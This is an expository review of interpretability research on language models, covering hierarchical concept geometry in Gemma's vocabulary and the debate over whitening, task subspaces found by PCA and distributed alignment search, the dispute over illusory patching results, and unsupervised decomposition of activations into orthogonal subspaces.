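The main tests used Gemma-2B, a small Google model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. Park and colleagues used the WordNet categories that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun and 364 verb categories. They estimated each category's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis (LDA) to find a direction along which the category's words have nearly equal projections, far from those of other words.

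The researchers estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. On a scale where members of the category should score 1 and other words 0, the held-out members averaged close to 1 for most categories, and random words averaged close to 0. The researchers then shuffled the vectors among the tokens, so that "dog" might receive the vector for "inflation", and the held-out words scored close to 0. Shuffling changes only which word has which vector, while the vectors themselves, the whitening and the number of dimensions stay the same. These results are good evidence that the categories occupy consistent directions in Gemma's vocabulary.

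They also computed how adding the vector for a contrast such as plant → animal would shift the log-odds of word pairs. Each vector has length one, and the table gives the mean and standard deviation of the shift over word pairs.

| Direction added | Shift in that contrast | Contrast further down | Shift in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal → reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal → food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
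| scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete → player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

This is weaker evidence of steering without side effects than it appears. The shift is the dot product of the added direction with the difference between two token vectors, so it is the same for every text and can be calculated without running the model. The added directions also came from the full word lists, including the words in the table. If token vectors were random draws with variance 1 in each of 2,048 dimensions, the difference between the averages of two lists of 100 words would shift those same words by about √(2,048/100 + 2,048/100) = 6.4, even if the lists were meaningless.

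The small average shifts in the lower contrasts aren't surprising either. After whitening, the difference between two random tokens has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4, along any direction. The spreads in the last column are about as large, at 1.1 to 1.5, but the exact theorem requires a shift of zero for every word pair. Park and colleagues do say that training is unlikely to produce exact representations.

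The cosine between the parent vector and the difference between child and parent tests the theorem directly. It was close to 0 across the noun and verb hierarchies in Gemma, and the noun results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar. Without whitening, the cosines were not close to 0.

### The objection

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argued that this geometry appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. They reran the original code on three other kinds of data:

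- Six groups of emotion words, such as "bliss" and "relief" for joy and "anguish" and "melancholy" for sadness. The joy words scattered around zero on the sadness axis, although one might expect opposites to have negative values.
- Five nonsense categories of about 100 random nouns each. One began with toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus and submarine. The plots again showed right angles and simplices.
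- The original animal categories with a random, untrained unembedding matrix, which produced the same shapes.

Their explanation starts with a vocabulary that has no more tokens than dimensions. Whitening then makes all the token vectors orthogonal, whatever they looked like before. (Strictly, subtracting the average leaves a small negative cosine between them, −0.2 for six tokens, but the symmetry required for the argument remains.) The theorem then holds for any hierarchy built from these vectors.

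Their example has six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. They declare a, b and c to be "bleggs" and d, e and f to be "rubes", and divide the bleggs into a "lant" (a), a "nant" (b) and a "blip" (c). Let each token vector have length one. The post sets the blegg vector to the sum a + b + c, which gives

(a + b + c)·(a − (a + b + c)) = 1 − 3 = −2

so the first right angle fails. The mistake is harmless, because Park and colleagues' rule for the length of a concept vector gives the average, (a + b + c)/3. The dot product of blegg with lant is then 1/3, and so is the dot product of blegg with itself. Their difference is zero, as the theorem requires. Blegg has a dot product of 1/3 with nant as well, so it is also perpendicular to lant − nant. Subtracting the rube vector (d + e + f)/3 from blegg changes nothing, because it is orthogonal to both a and b. The words mean nothing and the hierarchy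 is invented, yet all the right angles are there.

Gemma has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors orthogonal. But random vectors in 2,048 dimensions typically have cosines of only about 0.02, and Golechha and colleagues conclude that an invented hierarchy will still satisfy the theorem approximately. They also argue that nearly any set of categories forms a simplex, because a few points in a space of 2,048 dimensions will almost never lie in a common line or plane.

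### How far the objection reaches

The nonsense plots show that this kind of picture is uninformative, and a comment from a reader of the post explains why the pictures could hardly have come out differently. The mammal words are also used to calculate the animal direction, so plotting them against an animal axis and a mammal axis puts them at the top right more or less automatically. The reader later found that the code plots, on the vertical axis, only the part of the mammal vector perpendicular to the animal vector, so the axes are at right angles by construction. The same applies to the toasters and penguins. The nonsense plots don't show, however, that Gemma's real categories have no special geometry.

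The simplices are no better as evidence. A commenter on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique, repeated the experiment with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary and still found simplices, though their corners were nearer the centre than those of the animal categories. The size of a simplex might therefore distinguish real categories from invented ones, even though its shape does not. A fair comparison would use categories with equal numbers of words, since averages over short lists lie further from the centre by chance.

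The emotion example is weaker. Park replied that the plot showed only individual joy words, not an estimated joy vector. When he estimated both vectors from the critics' own lists, joy and sadness had a cosine of 0.22, compared with a chance scale of 0.02. The sadness vector had a cosine of 0.68 with the difference between the two, so they were not at a right angle. Park and colleagues' theory predicts a positive cosine for two kinds of emotion because siblings share the parent's component, though this still seems odd for opposites. According to one of the critics, Park and colleagues argued that joy and sadness are causally separable because some contexts make both more likely, so their vectors needn't point in opposite directions. The critics were still concerned about the implications for steering.

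Park also conceded that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the published version added several. Replacing the true parent with a random category moved the cosine far from 0. Park and colleagues conclude that high-dimensional geometry alone doesn't produce the right angles. They are correct, but the size of the change is less impressive than it looks. For a child and a parent of equal length with cosine ρ, the cosine between the parent and the difference is −√((1 − ρ)/2). If the two vectors are unrelated, ρ is near 0 and this cosine is about −0.71. It can be near 0 only if the child shares a large component with its parent.

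Shared words are enough to create that component. When Park and colleagues shuffled the token vectors but kept the lists nested, the cosine was still close to 0. Suppose the child category is {dog, sandwich, running} and the parent adds {France, scientist, diamond}. If the six vectors are orthogonal and of equal length, the parent's average has the same dot product with the child's average as with itself, 1/6 of the squared length of one vector. The difference between the averages is therefore perpendicular to the parent's average, as with the bleggs. Park and colleagues and their critics thus agree that nested lists produce the right angle regardless of what the words mean.

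The most important control separates the two explanations. Park and colleagues estimated each vector from its own random 70% of the words, so the child's sample no longer lay inside the parent's. The cosines stayed close to 0 for the real vectors but moved to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones. Random error can account for the shuffled result, because when the samples differ, errors in the parent vector enter the difference with a minus sign and don't cancel. For averages of unrelated vectors, I calculate an expected cosine of −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child, and −0.19 if it has three times as many. This doesn't happen with the real categories because their words have enough in common for two samples to give nearly the same average.

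So the control detects something real, but this may mostly be that the category vectors generalise to new words, which the held-out words had already shown. If the vectors were simple averages, a right angle would appear almost automatically. When mammals, birds and other groups make up all the animals, the animal average is the average of the group averages, weighted by size. The weighted differences between the groups and "animal" therefore add up to zero, and so do their dot products with the animal vector. This holds for any division of any list, whitened or not, so a real hierarchy could stand out only by how little the individual groups' dot products scatter around zero. LDA vectors aren't plain averages, and WordNet's larger categories seldom divide a parent completely, so the argument applies only roughly to the published results. A baseline that assigned the animal words to random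 subgroups would test it directly, because the subgroups would be meaningless but "animal" would not.

The objection is weakest for the similarities between siblings. Park and colleagues compared the cosines between category vectors with the distances between categories in the WordNet hierarchy. Siblings such as mammal and bird had clearly positive cosines, and shuffling the token vectors reduced these to around 0. The cosines between parents and children remained after shuffling because their lists are nested. Siblings' lists generally aren't, so their similarity has to come from the token vectors themselves. This supports the claim that the geometry of Gemma's vocabulary follows semantic categories, even without the theorem about right angles.

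### Is whitening the right choice?

Yao and colleagues point out that the dispute is over which inner product should define the right angles. The causal definition gives a reason to choose one, but the theorem's prediction and the whitening estimate are separate assumptions. If whitened vectors had failed the test, one could have blamed the estimate rather than the prediction.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) offers some practical support for whitening. Its authors saw no coherent meaning in the features that sparse autoencoders learned from the unwhitened unembedding matrix, unlike those learned from the whitened version. However, they judged example features by eye, and the result doesn't show that whitening recovers the model's own geometry. A sparse autoencoder minimises a squared distance, so a few directions of large variance can dominate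 its training, and whitening could help simply by giving every direction the same weight.

Some hierarchical structure doesn't depend on whether the vectors are whitened. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* examined Gemma-2B's vectors for 15-word trees from WordNet. Its theory predicts that the directions of greatest variance first separate the broadest branches, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish. The leading directions matched the predicted ones much better than they did when the researchers shuffled the words, and the conclusion was similar with and without whitening. The paper also repeated Park and colleagues' cosine test with separate 70% samples. Differences between child and parent were nearly perpendicular to the parent both in Gemma and in vectors derived purely from a model of word co-occurrence,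 though they weren't exactly perpendicular even in the noiseless version of that model. The near-right angles therefore don't require a mechanism in the network that keeps levels of a hierarchy independent.

### Hierarchies beyond the vocabulary

The tests so far use unembedding vectors, which are fixed for each token, but most of a model's computation involves activations that depend on context. Park and colleagues leave the geometry of the inner layers as an open question because whitening the unembedding matrix applies only to the last layer.

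*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) applied the test to activations for texts about mathematical concepts, in two models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. It whitened the activations, used LDA to estimate concept vectors for 32 mathematical structures, and tested 120 pairs of a concept and one of its ancestors. The cosine between the parent and the difference between child and parent should have been 0, but it was −0.67 to −0.68, compared with −0.70 for a random unrelated concept. If the vectors have equal lengths, the formula above gives a cosine of about 0.1 between a concept and its parent. Ratios computed from the same vectors should have made it possible to tell which concept contains which, but they performed at about chance.

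This counts heavily against the idea that hierarchical right angles are a general feature of language models, though it doesn't cleanly refute the original result, because both the vectors and the concepts differ. The results probably conflict because "mammal" and "animal" share words in WordNet, whereas a text about a special kind of algebraic structure may have little in common with a text about the general kind. If so, the right angles in Gemma's vocabulary are due in large part to how the word lists define a hierarchy.

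A model can also encode a hierarchy without any particular angles. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied middle layers in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. From prompts such as "Tokyo is part of", they estimated a linear map from the activation for "Tokyo" to a later activation for "Japan". They then ran the map backwards to find each parent's direction in the first space. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. They also studied hierarchies of people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

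The directions identified the correct parent in 74–84% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 1–2% when the researchers shuffled the parents within each level. In Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting the direction for the old parent and adding one for a new parent made the new parent more likely in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length. Steering worked less well than identification in other models, such as Qwen3 14B, where the directions identified the parents of organisms with 80% accuracy but steering succeeded only 12% of the time.

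Sakata and colleagues also tested whether editing the parent changes the levels above it. After they changed the country of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco in Llama 3.1 8B, the model also favoured Northern Africa over Western Asia and Africa over Asia, although they had edited only the country. Across all location edits that should have changed every level, the country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. In many cases the continent changed although the country did not, which wouldn't happen if the model looked up the new country's continent. The direction for "part of Morocco" may contain a good deal of the direction for "part of Africa", much as Park and colleagues' mammal vector contains the animal vector. These experiments don't test whether the rest of the Morocco direction is at right angles to the Africa direction.

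## Subspaces found for one task or variable

To look for a subspace for a variable inside a task, such as the number to add in a sum, an experimenter can change the variable while holding everything else fixed and measure the directions in which the activations move. If a few directions account for most of the movement, they span a subspace for that variable, and the experimenter can check whether it coincides with the subspaces for other variables or tasks. The category vectors in Gemma came instead from lists of words that share a meaning, which a task variable doesn't have.

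### Principal components of task activations

The simplest method is to average the activations for each value of the variable and apply principal component analysis to the averages. *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a rule from examples in the prompt. Each prompt gave five examples of adding the same number k, such as "3→8" and "10→15" for k = 5, followed by a new number and an arrow. The model could infer k only from the examples. Llama-3-8B-instruct answered 87% of the prompts correctly for k from 1 to 30.

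Hu and colleagues first narrowed down where the model holds k. For each of its 1,024 attention heads, they averaged the head's output at the final arrow over many prompts with the same k. Adding the averages from the right heads to the activation for a prompt without examples should make the model add k. A search that favoured small sets selected 33 heads, of which three carried most of the information about k. When they used the k-specific averages for those three heads and averages over all k for the other 30, the model added k correctly 79% of the time without seeing any examples. They also gave the model its five examples but replaced the outputs of the three heads with their averages over all k. Accuracy fell from 87% to 43%, whereas it barely changed when they did the same to random sets of three from the other 30 heads.

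Each head had 30 average vectors, one for each k, and six directions contained 97% of their variance. For 30 random vectors in a head's 128 dimensions, the top six directions would contain only about a third of the variance. Keeping only the part of each head's vectors that lay in its six directions lowered accuracy from 79% to 76%.

A small subspace is unsurprising when the tasks differ in a single number. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) predicts from simple regression models that task information will concentrate in few dimensions whenever the tasks vary along few coordinates. The arrangement of the 30 values inside the subspace is more informative. After a linear change of coordinates, the six components became waves that rise and fall as k increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10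 have the same height at 3, 13 and 23, so those four directions hold the units digit. The other two hold the rough size of k, and hence its tens digit. Units digits such as 3 and 4 are different points in the same subspace, rather than having subspaces of their own.

Hu and colleagues tested this by intervening on the strongest head's vectors. When they kept only the units part, the model usually got the units digit right even if the whole answer was wrong. When they removed that part, mistakes in the units digit accounted for nearly all the wrong answers. The two digits therefore occupy subspaces with different functions. Distances in the units subspace also reflect whether numbers share a units digit, since 3 lies almost on top of 13 but farther from 4. The evidence for waves is weaker for the tens digit because k stops at 30, so a wave with a period of 50 never completes a cycle, and many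 smooth curves could look like part of one.

The pattern was also weaker in Qwen-2.5-7B. Its three best heads recovered only 29% accuracy, compared with 91% when the model was given the examples. Only one of the three showed the waves, while the other two behaved differently across the ranges 1–10, 11–20 and 21–30. Hu and colleagues suspect that this is because Qwen splits numbers into single digits, whereas Llama has a single token for every number below 100. If so, the geometry depends on how the text is split into tokens as well as on what the numbers mean.

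### Distributed alignment search

Later layers may not use the directions of greatest variance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, selects directions by their effect on the output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher first guesses the algorithm and then searches for it in the network:

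1. State a causal model, a small program with named intermediate variables that solves the task.
2. Choose a layer and a token position, rotate the axes of the activation space, and assign a few of the rotated coordinates to one variable.
3. Patch those coordinates from a source input into a base input.
4. Compare the network's output with what the program returns when its variable takes the source's value. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make them agree more often, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.

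The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of input pairs for which the two outputs agree. The researcher must choose the number of coordinates in advance, although a variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number too.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes "p and q" from inputs of 0 or 1. It has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

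and returns "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Take p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 1 as the source. If the program takes p from the source, it returns "true". Replacing h₁ with the source's value gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is "false", so h₁ alone doesn't hold p. But the hidden activation equals p × (0.94, 0.34) + q × (−0.34, 0.94), which means that p has a direction of its own, 20° away from the first axis. Replacing the component along that direction gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, or "true". DAS has to find this 20° rotation.

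A subspace can score perfectly without representing the variable it appears to represent. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. DAS found a subspace that behaved with 100% accuracy like a yes-or-no variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". However, the subspace could be split into two parts that each held the identity of one word, so the activation represented the words rather than the relation between them. In a different network, trained to decide whether (w = x) = (y = z), the subspaces for "w = x" and "y = z" also scored 100%, but they didn't break down into parts for the individual inputs.

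*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that DAS assumes orthogonal subspaces, one for each variable and one for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. The right angles between variables in a single DAS solution are therefore not a discovery either. Only subspaces from separate searches can overlap.

### Can a patch work through unused directions?

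*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a patch can succeed even if the network doesn't normally use the patched direction. Its example is a network that copies its input. An input x produces the hidden activation (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third neuron carries the signal. The first has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero but would affect the output if it weren't.

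Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve the third neuron, changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as when patching the third neuron. This happens because the first neuron differs between the inputs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the second neuron, where it affects the output. DAS would give this direction a perfect score.

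Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, which completes texts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 indicate whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this information to copy the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 seemed to contribute little, but DAS found a direction in the space of its 3,072 neurons where intervening reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds, by 47%.

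The block's second matrix turns those 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space can't affect the output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction in those dimensions, the reduction shrank from 47% to 13.5%. Patching all 3,072 neurons slightly increased the preference for the correct answer. They also found a more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. By contrast, a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 141%, enough to reverse it on average, and by 128% after they removed a comparable part of it. This direction had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the later heads' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem because all updates at a token position pass through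 it, which leaves no way around the patch.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend DAS, which several of them helped develop. They first apply the removal test to the third neuron of the copying network, which carries the signal. Without its ineffective part, the direction (0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject the correct answer. This result depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length one, as in Makelov and colleagues' procedure, the patch gives 5 and the third neuron passes. But the suspect direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too, because only one direction can affect a single output. The toy network therefore can't resolve the dispute, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that its distinction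 between real and illusory directions is artificial, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges their roles.

The more important dispute is over the direction in GPT-2's feed-forward block, which changed only 4.2% of the model's answers. Wu and colleagues treat this as a null result. They report accuracies of around 85% in other work, and point out that a preference can shrink by half without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that consistently removes half the preference still matters. Wu and colleagues have the better case here against a general suspicion of DAS, because controlling most answers is very different from controlling about 4% of them. But the result with random weights is still troubling, because it shows that the search can produce an effect even where the block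 has learned nothing.

In their second example, which involved factual recall, Makelov and colleagues found a direction that, when patched, made a larger GPT-2 model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, although patching the whole feed-forward activation had a negligible effect. Wu and colleagues object that each such direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so training merely found a way to reproduce the source's answer. They recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones. This is compatible with Makelov and colleagues' recommendation to compare a subspace patch with a patch of the whole component, and a convincing result should pass both tests.

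### Weekdays, months and hours

Feucht and colleagues used DAS to find the subspaces whose overlap was discussed earlier, searching separately for each of their four tasks. In a question such as "What month is six months after August?", the variables were the starting point (August), the offset (six) and the answer (February). Replacing the starting point in "two months after April" with the one from "six months after October" should make the model answer December.

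The table gives interchange intervention accuracies in the residual stream at the last token. The accuracies for the starting point and offset are from just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, and those for the answer are from just after it.

| Task | Starting point | Offset | Answer | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% | 8 |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 8 |
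| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% | 14–16 |
| Sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% | 15–16 |

Right after the block, the accuracy for the starting month drops by about 80 points, which suggests that the block combines the starting point and the offset into an answer. These subspaces are in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues' objection is weaker. Wu and colleagues' demand for new test examples is harder to satisfy. Llama answered only about 70 of the 98 weekday prompts correctly, and Feucht and colleagues drew all 4,096 pairs of prompts from those, so although the test pairs were new, almost every prompt in them must also have appeared in training.

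The subspaces for the starting point and the offset, like those for the answer, overlapped across tasks more than random pairs did. If the overlap isn't an artefact of a low baseline, the model might represent months, weekdays and hours alike because they are all cycles, or it might use the same calculation for them.

Patching between tasks helps to decide whether the shared subspace holds a sum. If it does, patching from "6+8=" into a question about months should produce February, the fourteenth month counting from January. At layer 18, patches from sums into the three cyclic tasks produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time, and on months the model did about as well as it did without patching. In the other direction, patching from "six months after August" into a sum should produce 14. Over 60% of patches from months gave the predicted number, counting answers that were exactly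 100 too high. Even for questions about months that the model gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the patch produced the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of cases. Nobody had trained a subspace to pass these tests, so the results are better evidence than the accuracies in the table.

The results also suggest that the model uses a shared calculation rather than a shared idea of a cycle. Sums of 3 and 15 both give March, so they would be the same point on a circle of months, but patching them into addition problems produced different numbers. Feucht and colleagues found a circle of months at the token that names the month, but could not reliably find one at the last token until layers 22–25, after the model had computed the sum. At layer 18, they found waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, much like those Hu and colleagues found. They identified these waves with probes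 trained only on plain sums. Steering along the waves changed the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours, although this took ten times the normal amplitude.

The patches between tasks replaced everything in either task's subspace, so they don't isolate the part that the two share. Individual neurons provide more direct evidence of sharing. Feucht and colleagues selected 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of those in the feed-forward block, whose outputs point strongly into the answer subspace for sums. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the block to zero left it at 86%. All the neurons selected the same way for months and weekdays were among the 28, as were all but one of those for hours.

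The weekdays also show that overlap between subspaces doesn't establish which day corresponds to which number. Patches between weekdays and sums worked as predicted only if Monday counted as 5 instead of 1, and Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. Renumbering the days only moves points within the subspace, which doesn't change the principal angles. The overlap is good evidence that Llama adds weekdays and numbers with the same mechanism, but not that it puts Monday in the same position as 1.

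### The subspace that a whole text needs

A task subspace holds what changes when one variable changes. An informal experiment with Llama 3 8B instead aimed to find everything the model needs for a particular text. It stacked the activations from all 32 layers and every token of the text into one matrix and ordered the directions by how much of the activations they contain. It then reran the model with the residual stream restricted to the top n directions. The text's subspace was the smallest one in which the model assigned the text at least as high a probability as the unmodified model did. For a passage on the meaning of life, this subspace had 1,886 of the 4,096 dimensions. When restricted to it, the model generated new text on a related subject, though the text was rather ungrammatical.

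The subspaces for texts on different subjects overlapped almost exactly as much as random subspaces would. If the texts had needed the same parts of the space for grammar but different parts for their subjects, their subspaces should have shown some pattern of sharing. For two random 1,886-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, the squared cosines sum to 1,886²/4,096 on average, or about 868. The overlaps measured among four texts were within about 1% of the values for random subspaces of the same sizes. In a larger run with some 1,200 texts, even the least-used direction belonged to about half of the subspaces, so no direction seemed to be reserved for a subject.

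The measure is too coarse to detect task subspaces, so this result is little evidence against them. Suppose the subspaces of two texts share 16 identical directions, the dimension of the largest subspaces found by Feucht and colleagues, and are otherwise random. The sum of squared cosines rises from 868 to 873, or by 0.5%, which is less than the experiment's margin of error.

The procedure also tends to make the subspaces larger than necessary. It adds directions in order of size, so to include a small but essential direction it must also include every larger one. Text length may also affect the size of the subspaces, since the 32 × 60 = 1,920 activations from a 60-token text can't span more than 1,920 dimensions. In the larger run, the model wrote the texts without a prompt and most of them were mathematics exercises, which left little chance of finding directions for other subjects.

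The experiment shows that the model does not do all its work on a task in a few dimensions reserved for that task, although the phrase "the subspace for a task" can suggest that it does. When Feucht and colleagues patch eight dimensions, they leave the other 4,088 unchanged, and the model still needs many of those to process the question and produce a sensible answer.

### From pairs of subspaces to a taxonomy

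None of these studies recovers a taxonomy of tasks from the distances between the tasks' subspaces. Feucht and colleagues' four tasks are too few to test such a taxonomy. Separating plain sums from the three cyclic tasks is one of only four ways to single out a task, so a permutation test of that grouping can't give a p-value below 0.25. Patching between tasks also suggests that this grouping would be wrong at layer 18.

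Wang and colleagues compared subspaces in many models, but for only two behaviours, repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the truth). They found that further training by supervised fine-tuning moved each behaviour's subspace substantially, while further training with rewards mostly left it in place. These results suggest that principal angles can track how a model changes, but they don't show whether related tasks have neighbouring subspaces.

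Testing whether related tasks have overlapping subspaces would take dozens of tasks, grouped in advance, and the same search procedure for each. Choosing the prompts would be the hardest part, because two tasks that both use number words or share a question format could have overlapping subspaces for that reason alone. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by using prompts that differed only in k, but that isn't possible when comparing arithmetic with, say, translation, where the inputs themselves have to differ.

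## Splitting the whole space into orthogonal subspaces without labels

Distributed alignment search requires the researcher to name a variable before looking for its subspace. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) instead divide the whole residual stream into orthogonal subspaces using only the activations, then examine what each subspace encodes. If the subspaces match meanings, that is better evidence that activations have natural parts, because nobody specified which meanings to look for.

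### Which features share a subspace

Some features are mutually exclusive. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "under". Such features can have overlapping directions with little interference, because they never have to be read at the same time. Features that often occur together, such as a previous token and a topic, would distort each other if their directions overlapped, so training should push those directions towards being orthogonal. Huang and Hahn therefore expect each group of mutually exclusive features to have its own subspace, with overlapping directions inside it, and these subspaces to be orthogonal to each other. Elhage and colleagues had found that superposition requires sparse features, but Huang and Hahn suggest that mutual exclusivity may be the more fundamental condition.

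They tested this with the same kind of toy network, which compressed 40 features, in two groups of 20, into 12 dimensions. Each group had one active feature 75% of the time, chosen at random and with a value between 0 and 1, and none the rest of the time. After training, the network recovered all but 5.9% of the features' variance. All directions in one group were orthogonal to all directions in the other, while directions within a group overlapped. Each group occupied five dimensions.

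Whether the directions of different groups were orthogonal depended on how often the groups were active together and how many dimensions the network had. When each group was inactive 75% of the time, the directions of different groups began to overlap. With four groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 features, ten dimensions were too few, and the two larger groups shared space. With 16 dimensions, some features within the same group also became orthogonal.

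*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) found a similar arrangement in small transformers. The training sequences came from five hidden processes running in parallel. Each of the 432 combinations of outputs had its own token, so the tokens didn't reveal that there were five processes. Each process had a three-dimensional state. Tracking the joint state takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. Tracking each process separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10, and loses no information if the processes are independent once the token is known. During training, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the activations' variance fell to about 10, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. Even when the processes weren't quite independent, the transformers tended to use separate subspaces early in training, which made their predictions somewhat less accurate.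 Ordinary text is a harder case because its topic, grammar and vocabulary all depend on one another.

### Neighbour distance minimisation

Huang and Hahn's method, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), learns an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates the space and may also reflect it. It then cuts the rotated coordinates into blocks, one for each subspace. If ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is block s of the rotated activation Rhₙ, training minimises

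(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ ‖ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ − ĥₙ\*⁽ˢ⁾‖, subject to RᵀR = I,

where n\* is the activation closest to activation n within subspace s. An activation can have a different nearest neighbour in each subspace.

The three-dimensional network with a colour plane and a count shows why this might work. Suppose brighter colours have longer vectors, and take four activations:

- two bright red balls: (1, 0, 2)
- five darker red balls: (0.9, 0, 5)
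- five bright green balls: (−0.6, 0.8, 5)
- two darker green balls: (−0.54, 0.72, 2)

If we split the space into the colour plane and the count, each point's nearest neighbour in the colour plane has the same colour and is 0.1 away, and its nearest neighbour along the count axis has the same count and is 0 away. The objective is therefore 0.1. If we group the first and third coordinates and leave the second separate, the points in the new plane are (1, 2), (0.9, 5), (−0.6, 5) and (−0.54, 2). Their nearest neighbours are about 1.5 away, and the objective rises to 1.56. The wrong plane mixes colour with count, so a close neighbour has to match in both. More data would shorten the distances but not remove the difference, because the typical distance between neighbours shrinks as 1/N for N points spread along a few lines but only as 1/√N for N points that fill a plane.

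The objective also has an interpretation that doesn't require features to lie along lines. The total correlation of the subspaces X₁ to X_S is

C = Σₛ H(Xₛ) − H(X₁, …, X_S),

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. C is zero only if the subspaces are independent. Rotation doesn't change the joint entropy, so anything that lowers the entropies of the individual subspaces also lowers C. A standard estimator computes entropy from the logarithms of nearest-neighbour distances, which is why shorter distances suggest lower entropy. Huang and Hahn call this interpretation heuristic, and NDM minimises the distances themselves because taking logarithms didn't help.

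The rotation doesn't determine how many subspaces there should be, so NDM finds the number by merging smaller blocks. For GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, it starts with 24 blocks of 32 dimensions each. After some training, it estimates the mutual information between each pair of blocks, which measures how much knowing one helps predict the other, and divides it by the pair's total number of dimensions. It merges pairs that score above a threshold and continues training, repeating this until no pair exceeds the threshold. This takes about two hours per layer on one H100 data-centre GPU.

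In the toy network with four groups and 12 dimensions, pairs of blocks that held the same group scored 0.55 and 0.49, and all other pairs scored below 0.03. NDM found the right number and sizes of subspaces in both 12-dimensional toy networks that Huang and Hahn tried. It came close in networks with 32 and 64 dimensions, where the rotation got stuck before it had separated every group. Huang and Hahn don't know why it was crucial in the toy networks to search for neighbours among only four activations at a time. In GPT-2, the best results came from searching about 410,000 activations.

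### Is a rotation enough?

Póczos and Lőrincz (2005), in *Independent Subspace Analysis Using k-Nearest Neighborhood Distances*, already used distances between neighbours to find independent subspaces. A typical application is separating recordings of a party where several groups are holding independent conversations. Szabó and Lőrincz (2007), in *Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the 'Curse of Dimensionality'*, explain that the separating matrix can always be orthogonal if the data are whitened first. NDM applies its rotation to unwhitened activations, so it assumes that the network already represents independent variables in orthogonal subspaces.

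Suppose activations encode two independent variables p and q, with equal variance, along the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which meet at 53°. A rotation that separated p from q would give uncorrelated coordinates, because independent variables are uncorrelated. Only one pair of perpendicular axes does that here, and its coordinates are proportional to p + q and p − q. A rotation alone therefore cannot separate p from q, but whitening followed by a rotation can.

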